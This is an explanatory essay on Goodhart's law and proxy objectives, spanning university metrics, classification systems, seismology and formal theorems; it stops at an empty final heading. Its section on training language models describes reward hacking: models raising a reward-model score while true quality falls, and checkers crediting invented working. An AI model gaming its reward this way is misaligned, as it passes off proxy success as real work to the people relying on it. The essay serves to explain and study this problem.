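# Proxy objectives: what goes wrong when a system maximises a number that stands in for value

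## What it means to optimise a stand-in for value

People and machines often pursue something valuable by maximising a number that stands in for it. A school raises test scores because it wants educated pupils, and an AI developer trains a model to earn high scores because it wants helpful answers. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied what happens to the valuable thing when someone tries hard to raise the number.

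A university department that wants good research can't measure research quality directly, so it might count publications and promote the researchers who have the most. The *goal* is good research, which is what the department wants whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The publication count is a *measure*, a procedure that assigns a number to each researcher. It becomes a *proxy objective* once someone tries to maximise it in place of the goal. The *optimiser* is whoever or whatever searches for ways to increase the count, which here includes both the researchers choosing projects and the committee choosing researchers. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard they search. A committee that considers publication counts alongside ten other factors applies little pressure, while one that ranks three hundred applicants by count and hires the top one applies a lot.

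In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth imagines a department that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish. At first the incentive helps and research improves. But time is limited, and researchers start to sacrifice qualities the count leaves out, such as originality and significance, until they are flooding journals with variations on one paper. Academics do report something like this. In *When university metrics backfire*, Shehata (2026) drew on 52 interviews across 18 UK business schools and found people managing their publication portfolios and fitting research topics to what they thought journals expected. Interviews can establish that academics respond to metrics in these ways, but they are much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is or whether the research got worse.

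### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, although the wording most people quote is someone else's.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks elsewhere were moving in a similar direction. To control inflation, each tended to choose as an intermediate target whichever measure of the money supply had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat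 anyway, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the central banks had chosen as targets. So Goodhart remarked, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

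The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar view at about the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that his version arguably came first. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social statistic, such as a crime rate, to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He applied this to school tests. Test scores may well be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but when the scores become the aim, they stop indicating much and the teaching suffers too.

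The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who wrote a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this Goodhart's law. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects to get one.

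These wordings differ slightly, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's describes a relationship between two quantities that stops holding, and Strathern's describes a measure that stops being informative. Only Campbell's includes damage to what is being measured. A degree class, for example, can stop distinguishing between students without anyone having learned less. Some later versions depart further from the originals. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something "inherently changes user behaviour". That would cover measures that nobody has made a target, though the entry also quotes Strathern's sentence.

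### Three kinds of proxy

How a proxy can fail depends partly on how it relates to the goal, and Neth separates three possibilities.

A *subset proxy* covers only some of the features that matter. If the department cares about both the amount of research and its originality but counts only papers, its proxy omits originality. Neth concentrates on subset proxies because limits on measurement tend to produce them.

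A proxy can also include every relevant feature but give them the wrong weights. Suppose the true value of a researcher's work is three times its originality plus its volume, but the department does not know the weights and just adds the two. Work with originality 5 and volume 3 is worth 18 and scores 8. A colleague's work with originality 2 and volume 8 is worth 14 and scores 10. The department promotes the colleague, whose work is worth less, even though it measured both features correctly.

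A *correlated proxy* measures something that is not part of the goal, in the hope that the two move together. Citation counts are a fair example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe how institutions that want good scientists judge them by the "impact" of their work and then, because impact is also hard to measure, by the number of citations. On this account, nobody values citations for their own sake, and institutions use them because good work has tended to attract them.

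Real proxies are often mixtures, and it can be hard to tell which kind one has. A publication count is a subset proxy if the volume of research has some value in itself, and a correlated proxy if it has none. The classification still matters because different kinds need different fixes. Measuring something the proxy leaves out may fix a subset proxy, and better weights may fix a badly weighted one, but neither helps once a correlation has broken down.

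### Training a language model against a reward

In machine learning, the optimiser is a training algorithm. A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Given a question, it draws an answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to each answer it could write, so the same question may get different answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The result is a *base model*, which continues a text plausibly but has no special tendency to be useful to the person asking.

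Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a language model useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, building a reward model, and training the language model to score well on it.

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It does the job that a hand-written formula for the reward used to do, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the network learns to assign scores whose differences predict what people will pick. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

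probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference between scores affects the chance, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own.

The last step is repeated over many questions. The language model writes answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody supplies a correct answer at this stage, so the language model becomes more likely to give whatever answers the reward model scores highly.

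*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that replace the reward model with another AI model as judge, or with a program that checks the result, for instance by running tests on computer code. An automatic check is in some ways more reliable than a learned score, but a checker that looks only at the final line gives full marks to both a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented working. Wang and colleagues therefore count all of these signals as proxies.

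Developers usually also limit how far the training can move the model. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before the loop began, called the reference model (theorists often call it the base model, whether or not it has had some fine-tuning), and measure the trained model's distance from it with the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than it was under the reference model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the reference model answered politely half the time and bluntly half the time, a model that is polite 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from it, and one that is always polite has about 0.69. A model that always gives an answer the reference model gave once in a hundred tries has a KL divergence of 4.6. Making a rare answer the normal one therefore increases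 the KL divergence much more than changing the mix of common answers.

The algorithm then maximises

reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is a number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, lists what can come out when training goes too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The penalty discourages such output only indirectly. It depends on distance alone, so a move toward better answers costs exactly as much as an equally long move toward worse ones. The KL divergence also gives researchers a convenient gauge of optimisation pressure, which is hard to come by in a university department.

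### Short of the best, or worse than before

The result of maximising a proxy can be bad compared with the best attainable outcome or compared with the status quo. Neth calls the shortfall from the best attainable outcome *ideal proxy loss*, which is the value of that outcome minus the value of the outcome that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the status quo minus the value of the outcome that maximises the proxy.

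Suppose that someone could score the department's research out of 100. It stands at 60, the best it could reach is 80, and maximising publications takes it to 70. The ideal loss, measured from the best score, is 10. The actual loss, measured from the starting score, is minus 10, so the department gained. A neighbouring department has the same best score and also ends at 70, but it starts at 75. Its ideal loss is also 10, but its actual loss is 5. Maximising the same crude proxy helps the first department and harms the second because a bad starting point is easier to improve on than a good one.

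Ideal loss can never be smaller than actual loss, because the status quo is one of the attainable outcomes. Ideal loss is also easier to show, since few proxies lead to the very best outcome, but it may not be much of a reason to give up the proxy. Finding out what really matters takes resources too. If reading every paper closely would take time worth 15 points of research, a count that loses 10 points is the better choice. Actual loss is more serious, because it means the department would have done better to leave things alone. Neth points out that neither kind of loss requires value to come in exact units. Asking whether there is any ideal loss requires only that some outcomes are best, and asking whether there is any actual loss requires only a ranking of outcomes as better or worse.

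It is hard to demonstrate an actual loss outside a model. Australia once tied research funding to publication counts, and Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that the country's share of papers in a major index rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. The pattern resembles Neth's department on a national scale, but van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) redid the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded that Butler's main conclusions were wrong. The case is probably weak evidence either way. Citation impact is itself a proxy for good research, and comparing Australia with its earlier self is only a rough substitute for comparing it with an Australia that never adopted the formula.

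### The curve

Neth graphs a pattern that underlies much of the writing on proxies, with optimisation pressure on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical. The proxy rises throughout, while the goal rises with it at first, then levels off and falls. *Overoptimisation* is the stretch where the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where high reward goes with genuine quality early in training but the two diverge under strong optimisation.

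If the goal rises and then falls as the optimiser raises the proxy, then just past the peak it is still higher than where it began, and it may stay higher however long the optimiser continues. The peak is the best point on the path the optimiser took, but a better outcome may be attainable off that path. Neth allows that the goal may instead fall from the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further maximising becomes useless to the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it becomes harmful. By "harmful" they mean that the goal is falling, so even a strong case can end above the status quo.

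Drawing the lower line requires a way to measure the goal, which people using a proxy lack. Experimenters get round this by using a large reward model, whose score is called the *gold reward*, in place of human judgement. They train the language model against a different reward model and track both scores during training.

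## How turning value into a number removes context

Turning value into a number discards information. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that some of this loss is inherent in the method, however careful the people using it are. Institutions want numbers that strangers can read, exchange and add together. They get them by *decontextualisation*, removing information that makes sense only in a particular setting.

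Nguyen's simplest example is his own marking. He gives every student essay several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. In the comments, he can judge an ambitious paper on its originality and an explanation of Aristotle on its rigour, and he can give a future journalist advice about prose. He can also refer to conversations that an outsider would not follow. The grade contains none of this, but a law school admissions officer who has never met the student or the teacher can read it, and the university can average it with the student's other grades. Nguyen calls this a trade-off in which data becomes portable and easy to aggregate but loses nuance and sensitivity to context.

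To turn a pile of essays into a grade average, an institution chooses categories, uses a procedure to assign each essay to one, records the results, and averages them. Each step discards information that the institution would find hard to keep.

### Choosing the categories

To count cases, someone must first decide which ones to treat as the same. In *Sorting Things Out*, a history of classification systems, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star study how institutions make these decisions. On their account, a category preserves the differences between the cases inside it and those outside, but not the differences among the cases it groups together.

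Bowker and Star's best-known example is the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to compile statistics on deaths and injuries. The version they examined had separate codes for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world, it had one code for cliffs and a catch-all category that included embankments, haystacks and trees. Hospital managers could therefore use the codes to count falls from beds, but not falls from trees. Bowker and Star attribute this pattern to the public health officials of industrial countries, who used the system and wanted distinctions they could act on.

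Those officials had practical reasons for dropping the rest. Figures from different offices can be added together only if every office uses the same codes, and no office can store or process everything. Nguyen notes, from the same book, that early death statistics could not include more causes than the standard form had lines. Adding a cause later meant persuading hundreds of national offices to change their forms, and every change made the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

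Later revisions have put some of the context back. The tenth revision, which appears in the NHS's *Chapter XX*, gives trees their own code, though it still puts haystacks, quarries and wells in a remainder category with docks and cherry pickers. For the eleventh, Find-A-Code's *PA61 Unintentional fall from a height of 1 metre or more* shows a single code that covers both cliffs and scaffolding, to which a coder can add codes for the place, the activity and the object involved. This is an improvement, but it depends on someone at the hospital knowing these details and taking the time to enter them. The added codes are also categories, so each one still groups together cases that differ.

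### A procedure that anyone can repeat

Once the categories exist, someone has to assign cases to them, and a large institution needs its employees to do this in the same way. Nguyen illustrates what is lost with an example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, which took it from Witold Kula's history of land measurement. A *hide* was the amount of land that would support an average family. The number of hides therefore showed how many families an area could support, but to work it out an assessor had to understand the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how a drought would affect them all. An acre is only a measure of area, so a surveyor from anywhere can count acres. Nguyen says that societies tend to switch from hides to acres when large central bureaucracies replace local government.

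The example shows how much more local knowledge a hide demands than an acre, but it is weaker evidence that bureaucracy caused the change. The acre itself began as the land one man could plough in a day with eight oxen. English kings managed to tax by the hide for generations, although by the Domesday survey of 1086 it had become a unit of taxable value, and officials had lowered many great landholders' assessments to reduce their tax. *From Rights to Land* links the shift in how people surveyed land to the rise of agrarian capitalism and finds that state formation had relatively little to do with it.

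Ordinary people sometimes wanted the standard unit too. *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences* (Porter, 2015) describes how, in early modern Europe, one town's bushel differed slightly from the next town's, and local rules determined whether to heap the grain and by how much. Buyers and sellers often haggled over the measure instead of the price. French petitioners asked for fixed measures to protect them from their lords' discretion.

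A standard procedure provides what Nguyen calls *mechanical objectivity*, meaning that anyone, or anyone with a given training, can carry it out and get about the same result. People easily confuse this with accuracy, which means capturing what matters. American law, for example, commonly sets the limit for drivers at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. The limit is there because of impairment, but some people are impaired below 0.08% and others are not impaired above it. A doctor who knew the driver well might judge better, but the police need a test that gives the same result whichever officer administers it, and nobody has found one for impairment itself. The voting age similarly stands in for maturity, which no clerk could assess.

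*The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), a reply to Nguyen in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts most of his argument but defends thresholds such as legal age limits. Some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 45-year-olds are foolish, but the reply argues that society still needs a somewhat arbitrary line if the law is to treat citizens equally. In Florin and Porter's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who gets help according to their own sense of need. These officials may respond to the suffering of people near to them, but such a system is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different, even if no official means any harm. Removing context is therefore sometimes the purpose of a procedure, because a fair official should ignore context such as an applicant's accent and family connections.

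A rule strict enough to keep out favouritism usually keeps out expertise as well. Judging which art deserves public money takes knowledge of the particular medium, and an expert on jazz may know nothing about video games. The wider the audience for a number, the less its makers can rely on such specialist knowledge. Nguyen reports an example from the sociologist Jennifer Lena. When the US Congress began to worry about nepotism and corruption in grants from the National Endowment for the Arts, it imposed ticket sales as a measure that the public could understand. Anyone can check sales figures, but they don't measure originality.

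Experts have often resisted this. Nineteenth-century British actuaries told parliamentary committees that a sound insurance company depended on judgement, and that uniform rules from the state might produce "uniform errors" (Porter's book, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers*, 2024). The actuaries had a financial interest in keeping their discretion, but their statistical point is good. When many people judge cases separately, some of their mistakes cancel out in the total. A rule that misjudges one kind of case misjudges every case of that kind in the same direction, so adding more cases does not cancel the error.

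Fixed procedures also depend on the world staying the same. In *Rules*, a summary written for the Next Big Idea Club, the historian Lorraine Daston contrasts thick rules, which come with examples, caveats and exceptions, with thin rules, which suit a world where averages are reliable and the future resembles the past. Just-in-time supply chains ran on thin rules until the pandemic. In *The Score* (2026), quoted in Henderson's *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, Nguyen worries that people have started to use mechanical rules automatically, even where the situation calls for judgement, though he does not object to such rules in general.

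### Recording the result and adding it up

The database Nguyen uses for grades has a box for notes, where he can record that a student wrote an essay during a family crisis. But notes cannot be added together or averaged, so the averages that senior administrators see reflect little of this context. An administrator responsible for thousands of students could not read all the notes anyway.

Averaging grades then removes distinctions that the separate grades had kept. If an A is worth 4, a B 3 and a C 2, a student with an A in one course and a C in another has the same average as a student with two Bs. The first student may be a gifted writer who struggles with statistics. *What Numbers Do*, the foreword to a book on quantification, describes the general effect as turning differences of kind into differences of degree.

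Things that have no common unit are even harder to add up. From the 1930s the US government greatly expanded its dam and water projects, and Congress required engineers to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. The engineers had to express lives, recreation and scenic beauty in dollars, even when they found this implausible or immoral, because, as Porter writes, "what was not quantified tended to disappear". A family with traditional ties to a valley could either accept a price for those ties or see them left out of the total.

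### Unlike cases with the same number

The value of an action *a* depends on the context *c* in which someone takes it, so we can write it as V(a, c). A measurement procedure records only some facts about the action and its context, r(a, c), and calculates a number from that record, M(r(a, c)). Two cases with the same record therefore get the same number, however much their values differ.

Suppose Ada and Ben each walk 8,000 steps a day. Ada is healthy, but Ben has a stress fracture in his foot and should be resting. The walking is worth +6 to Ada's health and −4 to Ben's, but a score based on steps alone must be the same for both. If the score is 1, halfway between the true values, it is wrong by 5 for each of them, and moving it closer to Ada's true value moves it further from Ben's. More generally, if two cases with the same record differ in value by D, any score calculated from that record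 is wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. A better formula can't fix this, because the record no longer contains the information that distinguishes the two cases.

Step counts could still be useful to Ada and Ben's clinic. If 19 of its 20 patients are like Ada and only Ben is injured, the average value of their walking is 5.5. If the clinic assumed 5.5 for everyone, it would be right about the group as a whole, off by 0.5 for each of the 19, and off by 9.5 for Ben. Numbers without context often work well for populations and badly for unusual individuals, and large institutions usually want to know about populations.

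### Whether richer data can restore the context

Recording the fracture as well seems an obvious solution to Ben's problem. The education writer Stephen Downes (2024), in a reply also called *The Limits of Data*, argues that Nguyen's trade-off holds only for data aggregated from many people in many settings, and that data about one person in one setting can be as nuanced as anyone likes. He would also have people collect all types of data and look for patterns instead of sorting cases into classes in advance.

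Downes is right that digital records don't have to be crude. A doctor with Ben's step count, X-ray and pain diary understands him much better than she would from the step count alone. But she can use these records because she knows Ben and has medical training. If an insurer wants to compare him with 50,000 other patients, someone has to decide what in his diary corresponds to what in theirs, which means sorting the entries into categories again. Nguyen's claim was about data that has to be used outside its original context, and he allows that data made by specialists for other specialists can keep more of that context. Collecting "all types" of data is also not quite possible, because someone still chooses the sensors and the questions.

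Language models can read far more free text than any administrator could. A university could in principle keep every teacher's comments and have a model read them all, instead of discarding them because there are too many. Two recent lines of research have tested what happens when a model turns text into a number.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compared how models from seven companies scored the same 1,946 transcripts of managers at large American firms answering analysts' questions. All seven models received identical definitions, scales and instructions for 13 measures, such as how positive the answers were or how much integrity the firm's culture showed. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, where 1 means they ranked the transcripts in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. It was 0.85 for positivity but only 0.32 for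 integrity. Only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models giving higher scores than others throughout, and the rest from models scoring particular transcripts differently. A researcher relating one of these measures to share prices could find a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on the model.

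Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, on the task with the most explicit rule. That task was to count the words that name specific things, such as people, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. Much of the disagreement came from bad counting. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 transcripts with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, agreement between the two companies' models on this task rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The models had no tools, and a simple program could count the length exactly, so this failure probably doesn't matter much in the long run. Agreement on how clearly a manager spoke rose only from 0.68 to 0.73, and it is harder to see what would settle a disagreement about that.

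These tests measure whether models agree, and models could agree and all be wrong. But mechanical objectivity requires agreement, and a hospital that replaces one model with another has the same problem as a tax office whose new clerk measures land differently. The hospital could insist that everyone use the same model. The scores would then be repeatable, but any quirks of the model would become the uniform errors that the actuaries warned about. Averaging the seven models' scores helped in part, giving a reliable ranking of the transcripts on ten of the 13 measures but reliable score levels on only five.

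The other line of research asks models to predict how people rated an experience from 0 to 10, based on what they wrote about it. Models tend to bunch their answers on a few values, and *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) concludes that the scale itself becomes a source of error because models do not relate to the numbers as human raters do. Even better models may be unable to predict some ratings from the text, since a guest may write three paragraphs about a rude waiter and still give the evening a 9. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) gives two possible explanations for predicted ratings that are too low: the text may emphasise different things from the rating, or the scoring method may be avoiding the ends of the scale. It notes that its design cannot fully separate the two.

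AI that reads text therefore changes the trade-off without ending it. An institution gains a lot by keeping the full comments, because it can go back to them with questions that nobody thought of when choosing the categories. But if it reduces the comments to one score per student, students who differ in ways that matter can again end up with the same number. It could ask for a written judgement of each student instead, but then it would have thousands of judgements that cannot be added together.

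### What seismologists gained by leaving people out

In at least one science, though, researchers arrived at a good measure by removing context. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, describes how seismologists learned to measure the size of an earthquake this way.

Seismologists began with *intensity* scales. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". One earthquake had different intensities in different places, and residents helped measure them by sending in reports. Maps of the results showed which areas were dangerous and where towns needed stricter building rules. But intensity worked poorly as a quantity, because nobody had grounds for saying that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from V to VII, and the signs could point to different levels for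 the same earthquake in the same place.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a *magnitude* scale, which gives each earthquake a single number:

magnitude = log₁₀(A / A₀(d)).

Here A is the largest wave a seismograph records at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the wave a reference earthquake would produce at that distance. A wave ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale connects the seismograph's record to the physical event at the source. An earthquake's moment is the area of the fault that slipped, times the distance it slipped, times the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists can measure moment consistently across regions and instruments, and they have used it to discover details of the Earth's interior.

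To measure earthquakes as a quantity, seismologists had to stop measuring what residents cared about. Ohnesorge argues against philosophers who hold that a measure is legitimate if its designers align their choices with the values of the people it affects. That view assumes designers have several workable ways to build the measure, and Ohnesorge thinks seismologists did not, since a century of work on intensity had produced no real progress towards a quantity. Ohnesorge concludes that the assumption is frequently false, but one historical case cannot show how often it fails, or even that seismologists had no other route. The case is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks a measure always improves as it includes more of what people value.

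The earthquake example does not refute Nguyen, though, and part of it supports him. Seismic moment turned out to be of little use for mapping danger, because damage depends on the ground and the buildings in a particular place. In the twenty-first century seismologists revived intensity scales based on residents' reports, which they now use alongside seismic moment. Seismologists also had a physical quantity at the fault that stayed the same whoever measured it, an advantage that universities and arts councils may lack. Ohnesorge doubts that anyone has shown well-being or mental health to be quantities in this sense, and the case for artistic quality seems at least as doubtful. Without such a quantity, removing context may produce a number that everyone can agree on but that measures nothing in particular.

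### Describing and setting targets

The seismologists also weren't trying to raise or lower the seismic moment of any earthquake. Losing context usually does less harm when a number is a description than when it is a target, because people can still look elsewhere for what the description leaves out. The statement that Ada and Ben each walk 8,000 steps is true, and a doctor who reads it can still ask Ben about his foot. Counting Ben's steps also doesn't make him walk any further.

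Suppose an insurer offers a discount for every extra thousand steps. Ben may know that he should rest, but he has the same financial reason to walk as Ada. He may also come to see the step count as what being healthy means, which Nguyen calls value capture. Suppose also that an extra thousand steps a day adds 0.5 to the value for a healthy patient and takes away 2 for an injured one. In the clinic with 19 healthy patients and Ben, the group gains 7.5 in total if everyone responds, although Ben is worse off. In a clinic where five of the 20 patients are injured, the group loses 2.5. The step counts are equally correct in both clinics, but the insurer cannot tell from them which clinic the discount will harm. Because step counts are so easy to use across different settings, it can offer the same discount in both.

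Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied international efforts against sex trafficking. At the time, these efforts relied on a US State Department measure based on how many traffickers a country convicted. Convictions are much easier to count than trafficking, and the figure is a useful description of what the courts have done. But poverty drives trafficking, so if a country reduces poverty, fewer people may be trafficked and there will be fewer traffickers to convict. The measure then makes the government look as though it has failed when it has done the right thing.

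## Why features the measure omits are given up

Most valuable things take time, money or attention to maintain. If a measure omits one of these things, an optimiser can usually raise the measure by spending those resources on what it does count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources mathematically to find out how much people lose when they give a machine an incomplete objective. The model applies equally well to a school, since nothing in it is specific to machines.

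### A shared budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that matters. For a school, the features might be reading scores, curiosity and kindness. The goal depends on all n features and rises whenever any of them does. The proxy depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, and rises whenever any of those k does.

The optimiser faces two limits. Each feature has a lower bound, and all the features draw on the same limited resources. Increasing any feature uses more of these resources, and the total used cannot exceed what is available. The optimiser can take any route through the states that these limits allow, as long as the proxy ends up at its highest possible value within them.

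Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose the school has reached the highest affordable proxy score, and curiosity, which the proxy omits, is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower curiosity slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because curiosity does not enter it.
3. The new state costs less than the old one, so part of the budget is now free.
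4. Spend the free part on reading scores. Costs change without sudden jumps, so some small rise in reading scores is affordable.
5. The proxy score is now higher than the highest affordable score, which is impossible. Curiosity must therefore have been at its lower bound already.

The same steps work for any other omitted feature. Neth points out that the result also covers proxies correlated with the goal, because the steps don't depend on what the goal is. If people care only about x and the proxy is y, fully optimising y takes x to its minimum, however closely the two moved together before.

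The theorem describes only the end state of optimisation, not how long it takes to get there or what happens on the way. It also does not show that the end state is bad, because gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss of an omitted feature.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

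2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before.

The best state divides the budget equally, so each feature reaches about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises happiness lets beauty fall to zero, which still uses 1 unit of the budget, and puts the other 19 into happiness, which reaches about 4.25. The total is then also about 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4.

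Whether the total falls depends on where the world starts. If it starts at (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

The world that starts at (2, 2) also shows how a goal can rise and then fall. It uses only 8 of the 20 units of budget, so the optimiser could first raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which would take the total from 4 to 6. After that, any further gain in happiness reduces beauty. A small gain removes four times as much beauty at (4, 2), and nineteen times as much by the end. The last quarter of a unit of happiness removes both remaining units of beauty.

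Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content to its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of these four features. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, the proxy included only two of the features, and whichever two were chosen, the goal rose at first and then fell below its starting point.

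The best state in this example has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, an optimiser whose proxy adds up only some of the features will divide the budget equally among those and leave the others at zero. The total is then 10 with one feature in the proxy, 14.1 with two and 17.3 with three. A service that began with 4 of each feature, a total of 16, would therefore lose value by maximising any two of them and gain value by maximising any three, even though both proxies are incomplete.

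### When giving up a feature does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees a bad result. Their condition concerns the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. For every level of value u, however low, this set must be *compact*, meaning it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unaffordable or worse than u.

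If this holds at every level, then full optimisation of any incomplete proxy can push the goal below any level u, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From there the optimiser can make the same exchange as before, lowering an omitted feature and using the freed resources to raise a measured one, which gives a higher proxy score. The feasible state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore be worth less than u.

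The happiness example meets the condition. Suppose beauty could fall to −10, which we might call extreme ugliness. Happiness would rise by only another 0.07, because beauty at zero already took almost nothing away from it, and the total would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7.

The condition fails when giving up an omitted feature for a measured one never becomes a net loss. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising y also maximises the goal, whatever the lower bounds are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of diminishing returns is enough to rule out such cases. Roughly, the value a feature adds per unit of cost must shrink towards zero as the feature grows.

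Neth has two objections to compactness. One is that it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. The world that started at (2, 2) gained from optimisation because beauty could not fall below zero. People sometimes set such bounds themselves. If a planning law kept beauty from falling below 2, the optimiser would have to stop at (4, 2), where the total is 6, the same as at (3, 3).

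The other objection is that compactness excludes every goal that has a worst possible level. If nothing can be worth less than zero, then every affordable state is worth at least zero, and once we ignore the lower bounds those states go on forever. Neth shows how little this has to do with harm by replacing x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails. The optimiser still ends up at (4.25, 0), though, and that is still worse than (3, 3).

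Compactness is relevant to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that losses can be arbitrarily large, because losses are limited if there is a worst outcome. But it is a poor test of whether a proxy does harm, because the answer should not change when someone assigns different numbers to the same ranking of outcomes.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. One is *Minimal Balance*, which holds if every best attainable state has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Full optimisation takes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot end in a best state, and there is an ideal loss. The happiness example meets this condition because the best state has plenty of beauty. If a unit of beauty were worth a nineteenth of a unit of happiness or less, the condition would fail, because the best state would have no beauty. Maximising happiness would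 then be the right thing to do.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. A proxy is like a settlement that only some of them negotiated, and the best settlement would surely give something to at least one of those who were absent. This is only an analogy, since features are not owed a share. But the condition becomes more plausible as more features are omitted, because it holds if even one of them should be above its minimum.

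*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is currently above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the status quo. Full optimisation then leads to an actual loss. No feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25, so the state (3, 3), with a total of 6, meets the condition. The state (2, 2) doesn't meet it, because its total is only 4.

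Given the theorem, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion it is meant to support. The condition is still useful, because it replaces a question about a long process with one that people can often answer. Members of a university department may be unable to measure originality, but they could well agree that a department with none would be worse than the present one, however much it published. They might disagree about whether many more papers would justify a moderate fall in originality, and the theorem does not help there because it applies only to full optimisation.

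### Paying for the part that can be measured

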